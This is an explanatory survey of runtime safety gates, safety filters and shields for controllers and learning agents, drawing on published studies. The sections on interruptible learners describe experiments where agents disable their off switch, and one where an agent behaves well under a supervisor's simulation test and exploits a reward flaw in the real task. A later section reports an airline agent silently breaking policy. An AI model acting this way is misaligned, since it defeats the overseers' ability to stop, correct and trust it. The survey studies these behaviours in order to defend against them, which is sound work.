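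The argument depends on a correct starting state, an accurate prediction, a fallback that works and a gate that finishes its check in time. It also requires knowing the recoverable set, which takes one line of algebra for a car and a wall but is hard to calculate for a complicated machine. Engineers can calculate a region in advance, though it is usually much smaller than the true set. Alternatively, the gate can simulate the fallback at every step and check that it ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation works better in changing surroundings, but its predictions become less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer. A simulation that checks the state only at intervals can also miss a brief violation between checks.

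### Checking the fallback's plan during operation

The traditional Simplex architecture needs a fallback controller that has been proved safe beforehand. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out that there is no direct method for building one when the machine's behaviour is nonlinear. Their variant allows an unproven fallback, even a faulty one, and checks its plans during operation.

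At each step, the main system proposes a command, and the fallback extends it into a sequence ending with a command the machine can repeat forever, such as standing still. A verified decision module simulates the sequence. If the machine stays safe throughout the simulation, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command. If the check fails or takes too long, the module carries out the next command in the sequence it last stored.

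Suppose the module decides every tenth of a second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m, and reaction time is ignored. When the car is 28 m from a wall on a dry road, the fallback proposes one more step at full speed followed by braking. This plan needs 27 m, so the module accepts it. At 26 m, the same proposal still needs 27 m, so the module rejects it and follows the rest of the stored plan. The car brakes at once and stops 1 m from the wall.

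Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the main system and the fallback propose, as long as the module starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan. This holds because a safe plan remains safe after its first command has run.

This theorem would also hold for a module that rejected every command. A second theorem shows that the main system stays in control throughout if each of its commands leaves a safe continuation, the fallback always finds one, and the module always identifies it as safe. A fallback that plans badly therefore reduces performance, because the module overrules the main system more often than necessary, but it doesn't endanger the machine.

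In one demonstration by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks steered 15 simulated F-16 fighters across a circle, and two collided. With the decision module in place, all 15 crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern like a roundabout. The simulation shows that the method can handle a problem for which nobody had a proven fallback. The method still requires an accurate model, and the simulation doesn't test the model's accuracy. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this requirement overly burdensome, because conventional control theory makes the same assumption.

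### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex gate lets a command through or replaces it completely. A safety filter can change it slightly. Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive inside the recoverable set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the car, *h* can be 2ad − v². The filter requires that

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function that is zero when *h* is zero. In words, the margin may shrink, but the permitted rate falls to zero as the margin runs out, so the margin never becomes negative.

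The command enters through the way the machine moves. If *x* is the state, *u* is the command, and the motion follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the requirement becomes

∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

Here ∇h describes how *h* changes with each part of the state. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem many times a second:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to that inequality and the machine's physical limits.

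If the proposed command already satisfies the inequality and the limits, the closest acceptable command is the proposed one, and it goes through unchanged.

For the car, let *u* be its acceleration, with negative values for braking, and let α(h) be γh, where γ is a constant. The inequality then becomes u ≤ −a + γh/(2v). The table shows what this requires if the car is still travelling at 20 m/s in every row, with maximum braking of 8 m/s² and γ equal to 1 per second.

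| Distance to the wall | Margin *h* | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 320 | No acceleration |
| 35 m | 160 | Braking at 4 m/s² or more |
| 30 m | 80 | Braking at 6 m/s² or more |
| 25 m | 0 | Full braking at 8 m/s² |

With no reaction time, a Simplex switch could let the car continue at full speed until it is 25 m from the wall and then brake as hard as possible. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently. Doubling γ moves the intervention closer to the wall, so the car could still hold its speed at 35 m.

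The guarantee requires that some command within the machine's limits always satisfies the inequality. With this *h*, full braking always does. The distance to the wall would not work as *h*, because its rate of change is the car's speed, which a braking command does not change instantly. The inequality would then not contain the command, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Finding a suitable *h* for a complicated machine is the main difficulty of the method. The filter also minimizes only the present change to the command, and a larger change now might avoid several later ones.

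### Shields as winning strategies

A learning agent that chooses among separate actions, such as opening or closing a valve, needs a different calculation. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. Engineers write down the safety rule and a rough finite-state model of the environment. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing, whatever the environment does.

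To find this region, a program can start with the set of all safe states and remove each state from which the environment can force the play out of the set. Removing one state can make another fail this test, so the program repeats the process until nothing changes. It must finish because there are finitely many states.

Suppose an agent controls the inlet of a tank that must hold between 1 and 10 litres. Each second, an open inlet adds 2 litres and the users draw 0 or 1 litre. Once open, the inlet must stay open for at least three seconds. The agent has to decide before it knows how much the users will draw.

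If the tank holds 1 litre and the inlet is closed, the agent must open the inlet, because one more draw would leave the tank empty. Between 2 and 4 litres, the agent may open the inlet or leave it closed. From 5 litres up, it must leave the inlet closed, because three seconds of inflow with nobody drawing water would cause an overflow. A simpler gate that checks only the next second would let the agent open the inlet at 7 litres. A second later the tank might hold 9 litres, and the agent would have no acceptable action left, because keeping the inlet open could cause an overflow and closing it would break the three-second rule.

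A shield avoids such dead ends because the calculation has already removed every state without an acceptable action, so an agent that starts in the winning region can always continue. The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or check its choice and replace it if necessary. Either way, it blocks an action only if that action could lead out of the winning region, which Alshiekh and colleagues call minimum interference. The guarantee covers the agent's behaviour under the shield from its first random attempts onwards, but not what it learns there.

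The interference is minimal only relative to the rough model, which may include dangers that never occur in reality. The safety guarantee, however, requires the model to include everything the real environment can do. If users could draw 3 litres a second, no state of the tank would be in the winning region, since the level would fall even with the inlet open. Engineers who included this possibility in the model would learn before installing anything that no shield exists. If they instead assumed that users draw at most 1 litre a second, their proof would be valid for the model, but the real tank could still run dry.

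### When the model is wrong

The braking switch at 30 m works on a dry road. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop, plus the same 4 m for the delay, so the switch comes 24 m too late. The car hits the wall at about 14 m/s (50 km/h). The program does exactly what its designers proved it would do, but their proof assumed stronger braking than the wet road allows.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, show how much such differences can matter on a real machine. They built a Simplex controller for a wheeled robot intended for parcel deliveries, which had to stay within a metre of its planned path. The controller had two fallbacks: one with a target speed of 1 m/s, which could recover from more states, and one with a target speed of 1.5 m/s, which usually recovered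 sooner. The gate accepted a command if at least one fallback could recover afterwards, and it could switch between them during the recovery.

In the first tests, the simulated robot moved exactly as the model predicted. Its main controller steered in the wrong direction for three seconds, and the gate checked one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. In four sets of 1,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 98 cm from the path. Having both fallbacks let the main controller drift an average of 44 cm before the gate intervened, compared with 41 cm and 39 cm with each fallback alone.

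The team then ran a more detailed simulation, with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally tested the real robot on circular tracks. The table combines their results for different fallbacks and settings. The simulation used one track curvature and the real tests used three, so the two columns of distances are not strictly comparable.

| How far ahead the gate looked | Largest deviation, detailed simulation | Largest deviation, real robot | Safety violations per intervention, real robot |
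|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.3 m | 11.4 m | 27 of 48 |
| 0.25 s | 1.2 m | 2.3 m | 36 of 58 |
| 0.5 s | 0.8 m | 1.1 m | 3 of 129 |
| 0.75 s | 0.5 m | 0.7 m | 0 of 70 |

The setting that had been safe in thousands of matched runs failed in more than half of its interventions on the real robot. Even the detailed simulation suggested that half a second would be enough, but it was not quite enough. Looking further ahead worked because the gate intervened earlier, which left room for effects missing from the model. But the team found the 0.75-second setting by trial, so the evidence for the robot's safety at that setting is 70 successful interventions, not the original proof. Jäger and colleagues propose adding wheel slip and delays to the model so that engineers can derive the margin instead of tuning it.

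A robust margin does this by allowing for a range of conditions in the calculation. The recoverable set then contains only states from which the fallback succeeds under every condition in the range. For the car, an engineer who allows for wet roads would set the switch at 54 m or more. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to one-tenth-scale racing cars. Its program calculates all the positions the car could reach, given errors in its measurements and model, and switches to a safety controller if any of those positions overlaps an obstacle. The program also assumes that other cars will hold their speed and direction for a short time. If one of them brakes suddenly, the program may fail to predict a collision, however carefully it accounts for measurement errors.

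### Late detection and missing fallbacks

Even with a correct model, the gate can receive its information or finish its calculation too late. At 20 m/s, each extra tenth of a second adds 2 m of travel. Nesti and colleagues warn that the graphics processors that run neural networks are fast on average but have highly variable delays. A safety calculation needs a limit on the longest delay. In the delivery robot, the gate took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, nearly 150 times as long. That was still less than a tenth of the time available in each control step.

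The stored plan in Black-Box Simplex protects the system when a calculation takes too long. It doesn't help when an obstacle comes into view late, because the module checked the plan against surroundings without it.

Suppose the car's sensors can detect obstacles up to 40 m ahead. At 20 m/s on the wet road, the car needs 54 m to stop, so no fallback can prevent a crash once the wall comes into range. The gate would have had to limit the car to about 17 m/s before then. It can guarantee safety here only if it treats the road beyond its sensors' range as possibly blocked, which slows the car on every wet road, even when the road is empty.

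A disturbance may still push a system out of its recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a fallback that steers the system back towards the set when possible. They also cite a method for when a collision has become unavoidable, since limiting the damage may require a different manoeuvre.

### Switching back and forth

Near the boundary of the recoverable set, control may switch several times a second between the main system, which steers outwards, and the fallback, which steers inwards. This switching can make the system unstable, and it also wears out motors and brakes and makes the ride unpleasant.

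The usual remedy is a stricter condition for handing control back than for taking it away. In the F-16 fighter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) responds to dives towards the ground by rolling the aircraft level and pulling up, and it keeps control until the path is clear. Other systems require a person to reset them. The delivery robot's main controller regained control only in a small region around the path, well inside the recoverable set. Jäger and colleagues tried three thresholds within that region and found no consistent difference, probably because the region already provided enough separation.

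Designers can also blend the two controllers' commands, gradually giving the fallback more weight as the system nears the boundary. The result is smoother but harder to prove safe, because the commands can cancel each other. For example, if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average command can steer straight towards the tree.

Researchers disagree about whether safety filters eliminate this chatter. Hobbs and colleagues say they do, because the filters' corrections vary smoothly. Jäger and colleagues list chatter among the filters' weaknesses and choose Simplex partly to avoid it. Both can be right, since a correction that is smooth in theory can still jump back and forth when noisy measurements keep moving the system across the point where the filter starts to act.

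### The price of caution

A Simplex system that always used its safety controller would be safe but would give up the main system's performance, and each margin gives up some of that performance. A braking switch set at 54 m suits the wet road, but on a dry road it takes control 25 m earlier than necessary, or 1.25 seconds at 20 m/s.

If the car can tell whether the road is wet, it can use a different boundary for each condition, but if it mistook a wet road for a dry one, it would hit the wall just as it did with the fixed switch. The delivery robot adapts to bends in a similar way. Jäger and colleagues calculated its recoverable sets in advance for many narrow ranges of curvature. While driving, the gate uses only the states that are recoverable for every bend the robot might meet before the rescue is over. This permits more states than a single set for all possible bends would, but it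 makes safety depend on the estimate of the bend. Estimating it from a long stretch of path smooths out noise but can miss a sharp turn, while using a short stretch captures the turn but lets noise trigger unnecessary interventions.

The designers of Auto GCAS deliberately chose how cautious the system should be. Its requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would lead others to turn the system off. To find out when an intervention would count as unnecessary, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began no more than 1.5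 seconds before the last moment at which it could still succeed.

The right balance between missed and unnecessary interventions depends on how harmful each is. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, where failing to detect a person is much worse than reopening for no reason.

### When the monitor shares the main system's perception

All of these methods take the state of the world as an input. In the braking example, the gate is given the distance to the wall. In a self-driving car, a neural network may have to estimate the positions of obstacles from camera images, and the main system may rely on the same network. If the network misses a pedestrian, the main system proposes to drive on and the gate allows it, because its calculations, though correct, assume an empty road. A wider safety margin around detected obstacles doesn't help, because the pedestrian wasn't detected.

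Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, see this as a general problem for guards around AI. They would like guards to be simple, conventionally engineered and as little dependent on trust in learned components as possible, but in many systems a guard can't perceive its surroundings without them. This limits Sha's argument that engineers only have to verify the simple parts, because even if the switching program is simple, the perception it relies on is as hard to verify as the main system.

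They reply with diversity and defence in depth, using several layers of guards that rely on simpler or different methods. For example, a braking rule can use radar to measure the distance to whatever is ahead without recognising a pedestrian. The rule may also brake for a harmless object, so it has its own version of the office's trade-off between misses and false blocks.

As with two judges, the benefit of a second sensor depends on how often both sensors make the same errors. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million cases. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a common cause, such as heavy snow, both miss the same obstacle about once in ten thousand cases, a hundred times as often. Two neural networks trained on the same pictures may share far more than a tenth of their errors.

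A monitor can also respond to signs that its own information is unreliable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a perception component report how uncertain it is and mark what it can't identify as unknown, so that later components don't treat an uncertain result as fact. Auto GCAS has a cruder check that prevents a recovery if a supporting system has failed, because with a faulty orientation sensor, for example, it might turn the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. These measures catch reported uncertainty and detectable faults, but they don't catch wrong outputs that a network reports with high confidence.

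### Fallbacks where stopping is harmful

In the braking example, the safe state is a standstill, and the car can stay there. Black-Box Simplex explicitly requires the last command of every accepted plan to remain safe if the machine repeats it forever. Standing still on a motorway may not meet this requirement, because other cars can hit a stationary one from behind. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car steer to the side of the road before it stops, and that a drone fly to the nearest emergency landing place.

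An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so one proposed fallback is for a group of aircraft to fly in circles that don't cross, which gives people time to intervene. In a model that ignores fuel, the aircraft can circle forever. Real aircraft can do so for an hour or two, so the circles are safe only if somebody arranges a landing in that time. A guarantee should state how long the fallback remains safe and what takes over afterwards. Hobbs and colleagues describe a spacecraft whose fallback can be permanent. They include its fuel in the model and use orbits around another spacecraft that keep a safe distance without any thrust.

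A rescue can itself be dangerous. Auto GCAS does not pull up during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden manoeuvre could cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Having several fallbacks can help, because one may work where another doesn't. A related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine manoeuvres. But the additional choices need checking too. With a half-second prediction, all three of the delivery robot's violations occurred when it had both fallbacks, after the gate had switched to the faster one during a rescue.

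Fallbacks for different dangers can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, one design that Hobbs and colleagues describe avoids the ground first, even though the aircraft may then cross the boundary. A design that plans for both dangers together might avoid this, but it costs more to develop. If no manoeuvre avoids both, the designers have to decide which harm is worse, and a proof can only show that the system follows their ranking.

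Software agents have the same problem when they stop halfway through a task. An agent that is moving a company's records to a new database may leave both databases unusable if a gate halts it midway. The condition from Black-Box Simplex applies quite directly here. Before each step, the system needs a checked way to finish or undo the work from the state that step will lead to. If it has none, the gate must intervene before that step.

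## Systems that learn while being corrected

Overruling a system that is still learning can also change what it learns. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward. If a person or a gate overrides an action, the next reward depends on the intervention as well as the program's choice, so the intervention becomes part of the training data.

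*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing for that trip. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than it earns for sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside. The person only meant to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions changed the task it was learning.

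### Learning as if no interruption will recur

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, it ends up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such a learner has no reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them.

Whether a learner has this property can depend on a single term in its calculations. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of estimates, written Q. Each entry estimates the total future reward after a particular action in a particular situation. After every step, the program moves the entry for its last action towards a target:

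- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q available in the new situation)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action that actually came next)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A small example from their proof shows how Q-learning and Sarsa differ. A robot can stay at a job that pays 0.9 a step, where nobody interrupts it, or move to one that pays 1 a step. At the second job, a supervisor interrupts it at least half the time, and it earns nothing when interrupted. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the first job is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 1.8. The second would be worth 1 + 0.5 + … = 2 without interruptions, but is worth less than 1.75 with them. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, even if the supervisor imposed a different one, so its estimate for the second job reaches 2 and the robot moves. Sarsa uses the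 imposed action, so its estimate is below 1.75 and the robot stays at the first job.

A small change repairs Sarsa. The modified version, Safe Sarsa, updates its table with an action that its own policy might have chosen, rather than the one the supervisor imposed.

The proofs require the learner to keep trying every action in every situation. A stop button that always worked could prevent this, so the button has to fail sometimes, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong use, the button works with probability 1 − c/log *t* at step *t*. If *c* is 1, that is about 93% after a million steps. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable but lets the learner explore less. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the learner can get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreparable mistakes. A robot working near a cliff fits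 neither assumption, because trying every action would include going over the edge, and it might not recover from the fall.

Safe interruptibility also has a drawback when it works as intended. The robot learns nothing from the interruptions, so it keeps going out in the rain and someone has to keep bringing it back inside.

Whether a learning method ignores interventions depends on whether the quantity it estimates or maximises includes them. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep the ones that earn the most reward, include them fully. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) attributed the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning to whether a method learns the value of the policy it is following (on-policy, like Sarsa) or of another policy (off-policy, like Q-learning). *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that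 this explanation fails, because Sarsa with essentially the repair above is still on-policy, yet it ignores interruptions as Q-learning does.

Langlois and Everitt tested four learners in two small simulated worlds. In one, the agent could disable its off switch on the way to its goal. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its movements became random. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. The off switch and the whisky both change the agent's actions after it has chosen them, so a method that ignores such changes will ignore the whisky's effects as well as the supervisor's interventions. To get the right behaviour in both worlds, a designer must decide, for each kind of change, whether the learner should treat it as part of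 its environment.

In a third test, the reward had a flaw that the agent could exploit. The agent chose between a simulated task, which nobody supervised, and a real one with a higher reward. Before allowing the real task, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in simulation and stopped the agent if it exploited the flaw there. Ordinary Sarsa learned to choose the simulated task. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning kept choosing the real task and trying to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept stopping it. Q-learning received less reward than the other two algorithms, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because it made the flaw in the reward obvious.

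### A reason to leave the off switch alone

Safe interruptibility makes a learner indifferent to its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what positive reason a robot could have to let a human use the switch. In the game, the robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The paper shows that the robot has an incentive to wait if it is uncertain what the human wants and the human is somewhat rational.

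Suppose the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always judged correctly would allow the good plans and stop the bad ones, so deferring would be worth 0.6. If the human errs with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e.

Deferring is therefore better than acting only when the human's error rate *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if the plan is good with a probability *p* of at least one half, acting is worth 2*p* − 1 and deferring is worth *p* − *e*. Deferring is then better only when *e* is below 1 − *p*, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan gains nothing by deferring to a human who errs once in twenty cases.

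*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the original analysis for assuming particular mathematical forms for the robot's beliefs and the human's errors, arguing that these are typically unrealistic. It allows arbitrary forms of both and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. This makes the analysis more general, but the robot still defers only when it expects to gain.

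Critics who want more than this ask for corrigible agents, which cooperate when their developers try to correct them, even if their goals would otherwise give them a reason to resist. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, examines an agent with a shutdown button and separate goals for normal operation and for shutdown. The agent has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button if it expects to score higher in normal operation, and a reason to get the button pressed if it expects to score higher after shutdown. Adding a compensating term can make the two scores equal, but an agent that is indifferent to the button also has no reason to keep it working or to make sure that any new program it builds will obey the button. The four researchers wanted an agent that met all these requirements, but found no proposal that demonstrably did. *New paper safely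 interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where several of them worked, presents safe interruptibility as a new approach to the same problem. This approach covers interruptions during learning and leaves the other requirements open.

Yudkowsky's argument about "fully updated deference" is an objection to the off-switch game itself. The robot waits only because the human's decision carries information about what the human wants. A robot that can learn will eventually have extracted all the information it can use, and will then have no reason to wait. Correction matters most when the robot has become confident and wrong, which can happen if it started with a set of possible human goals that doesn't include the real one. Defenders can reply that a robot that really knows what people want no longer needs correcting, but that reply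 doesn't cover this case.

Suppose the plan in the earlier example still has a 60% chance of being good, but the robot's faulty model puts the chance at 99%. The robot will then defer only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time. If the human errs 10% of the time, the robot acts on its own and gets 0.2 on average instead of the 0.5 it would get by deferring. I think this is a good reason not to rely on uncertainty alone. The game leaves out one alternative, a Simplex gate, which takes control whether or not the main system gains from it.

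### Taking the shield away after training

An agent may come to depend on the external gate that determines who has control. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested this with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off its opponent, and it loses if it crashes. At each junction, the shield calculated the risk of a crash over the next few moves and blocked the riskier corridors.

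The main experiments compared agents trained with no shield, with a shield that only blocked moves, and with an "informed" shield that also penalized the agent 100 points for each blocked move. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each agent won after training. It covers the agents that earned points for cutting off the opponent, which required them to take risks.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
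|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with penalty | 741 | 925 |

The agents with shields earned more during training. In tests without a shield, the agent that had never had one won the most games and crashed least. In tests with a shield, all four agents did about equally well and none lost by crashing.

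An agent behind a silent shield never experiences a crash, so a blocked move can look as harmless to it as any other. The penalty helped because it supplies some of the missing information, but the shielded agent still did worse than an unprotected one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the shield penalises a move that might lead to a crash several moves later, while an unprotected agent gets its penalty at the crash itself, where the connection is easier to learn. The unprotected agent had to crash many times, which does no harm in Snake but would be unacceptable for a car.

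*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) found nearly the opposite in six small grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Agents without a shield broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and 1,023 times after training. Agents that always had a shield never broke it. When the experimenters switched the shield off abruptly partway through training, the agents broke the rule 502 times after training, about half as often as agents that never had one. When the experimenters phased the shield out, the number fell to 5.

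Two differences from the Snake experiment probably account for this. Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after the shield was off, and a gradual phase-out exposed the agents to a few penalties while the shield still blocked most dangerous moves. Their environments were also so hard that unprotected agents often failed to learn the task at all. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded agent survived the roughly 47 steps it needed to reach the exit and so had successes to learn from.

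In another of the six worlds, where the agent had to evade a faster robot, the shield made little difference to performance. It seldom blocked a move, and the moves it did block would rarely have caused a collision. Even with the shield, an agent moving at random reached the goal only 8% of the time, because blocking bad moves doesn't help an agent find good ones.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that adds shields to standard reinforcement-learning software. In one test world, agents had to cross slippery ground beside lava. Agents with a shield earned high rewards early and seldom slipped in, while those without one eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second world, with a patrolling opponent, only the agents with a shield learned to avoid capture. These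 comparisons support using a shield during training, but because the shield stayed on throughout, they don't resolve whether agents come to depend on it any further than the Snake experiment did.

### Retraining a controller after each override

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, deliberately use overrides as training data. Their main system is a neural network behind a Simplex gate. When the gate rejects a command and the fallback takes over, the network keeps proposing commands, but they don't affect the machine. A simulator works out where each proposal would have led one step later, and a training program uses the result to update the network. Proposals that the gate would have rejected receive a large penalty, and the others receive a reward for performance. The network regains control once the machine is well clear of the switching boundary, or once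 a simulation predicts no new override within a set time.

Before building this, the team compared two ways of training a network to balance a pendulum. In the first, whenever the network proposed an unrecoverable command, the fallback's command replaced it, and the network learned from the replacement. In the second, the network learned from its own rejected command, with a penalty, and that training run ended safely. Each network trained for a million steps and was then tested from 1,000 new starting positions. The networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 cases, after about 15 steps on average, while those trained with penalties never did so in 500 steps. The result was the same with two different learning algorithms.

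The networks in the first group were trained only on good commands, so their training data included no evidence that their own commands were bad. An office could make the same mistake by retraining its assistant on a log of completed payments, because the log would leave out every payment the gate had blocked.

Penalties look much better in this result than in the Snake experiment, but the two studies measured different things. Phan and colleagues counted the same rejected commands they had penalised, while the Snake experiment counted wins and crashes. Phan and colleagues also compared penalties against replacement, not against unprotected training, which did best in Snake.

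Retraining during operation worked well in two further simulations. In the first, a rover had to reach a target among obstacles. The gate overrode the rover's network in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 updates. The team then tested the network by itself from 1,000 starting positions.

| Updates | Runs that would have triggered an override | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
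| None | 100 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 |

Continuing the original training with three million more samples helped less than these updates did. Phan and colleagues attribute the advantage of online retraining to its focus on situations the system encounters. But the obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing, so the table gives little evidence of how the network would perform in a new environment.

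The second simulation was of an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Insulin can't be removed once the pump has delivered it, so the fallback can only switch the pump off, and the gate has to act before an excessive dose does harm. The team deliberately gave the network too little initial training. The gate overrode the network in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test of 1,000 runs, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did.

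Even after retraining, the rover's network would have triggered an override in 8 of 1,000 runs, so it still needs the gate. Phan and colleagues keep the gate in place, and their safety guarantee depends on it rather than on what the network has learned. Könighofer and colleagues likewise conclude from experiments with the game Snake that an agent trained with a shield should also operate with one.

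Penalising overrides gives a learner a reason to avoid them, which is the incentive that safe interruptibility removes. This is reasonable for the rover, because the gate checks every command against a calculated boundary and the network can avoid the penalty only by proposing recoverable commands. It is riskier where the learner can affect whether anyone is watching, as ordinary Sarsa did when it chose the unsupervised task. Penalising every override also treats each one as the learner's mistake. The warehouse robot did nothing wrong by going out to fetch boxes, and a penalty each time somebody carried it in from the rain would only make it learn sooner to stay inside.

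## Experiments with gates around language-model agents

A language-model agent reads a gate's rejection and plans its next action accordingly, so it can adapt during a task even though it normally isn't retrained until later. Ungated runs don't include this response, so the most informative experiments give an agent the same tasks with and without a gate. Other studies replay recorded runs through a monitor, which takes fewer resources but only measures what the monitor detects.

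### Exact checks that prevent silent errors

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested gates written as short programs that read a database. Their agent handled customer requests for an airline in τ²-bench, a public test in which a second language model plays the customer. The airline's policy forbids some cancellations and any change to the number of passengers on a booking, but the booking software carries out every correctly formed request. Nothing warns the agent, or the person reading its report, when it breaks the policy. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

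The team added four gates, which checked whether a booking could be cancelled, whether a baggage change followed the rules, whether the passenger count stayed the same, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it. When a gate rejected a request, it returned the reason to the agent. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the agent succeeded in 74 of 250 runs without the gates (29.6%) and 105 with them (42.0%). In a second set with three times as many runs, the success rate rose by almost the same amount, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent with the gates, as the share of tasks on which it succeeded in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

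A gate can raise the success rate here because a forbidden cancellation makes the task fail, but if the gate rejects it, the agent can still try something else. The gain was largest in the 26 of 50 tasks where a gate ever intervened. Success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% in those tasks and from 46.7% to 51.7% in the others, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

The gates differed greatly in accuracy. All 161 rejections by the cancellation gate were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 rejections blocked changes that the reference solution required. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the gain, but their test of removing one gate at a time from a larger set supports this only weakly. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points, and they give no error margins.

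The gates were written from the airline's policy and tested on the same 50 tasks, so the result may not carry over to new tasks. Part of the gain may also come from the explanations rather than the blocks. Such gates added nothing when tested with shop software that already refuses forbidden requests. The agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 with them, and the small drop came largely from a bug that blocked corrected requests.

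The gates also helped a stronger model, GPT-5.2, which succeeded in 61.2% of airline runs without them and 71.6% with them. This comparison used a single set of 250 runs per condition, and the margin of error around the 10.4-point improvement extends almost to zero.

### Rules that refer to earlier events

The cancellation gate needs only the current request and the booking record. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentSpec, the rule language mentioned earlier, as mostly working this way too. But some actions are wrong only because of what happened before them. For example, the office assistant's payment may look normal until someone notices that the account number came from an unsolicited email.

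Later rule languages can express such conditions. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present a system that records which messages and documents may have influenced each action. A rule can then block an outgoing email that depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, but allow it if it depends only on public material. They report that on AgentDojo the system was about as secure as an established method of tracking information flow and let the agent complete substantially more of its work.

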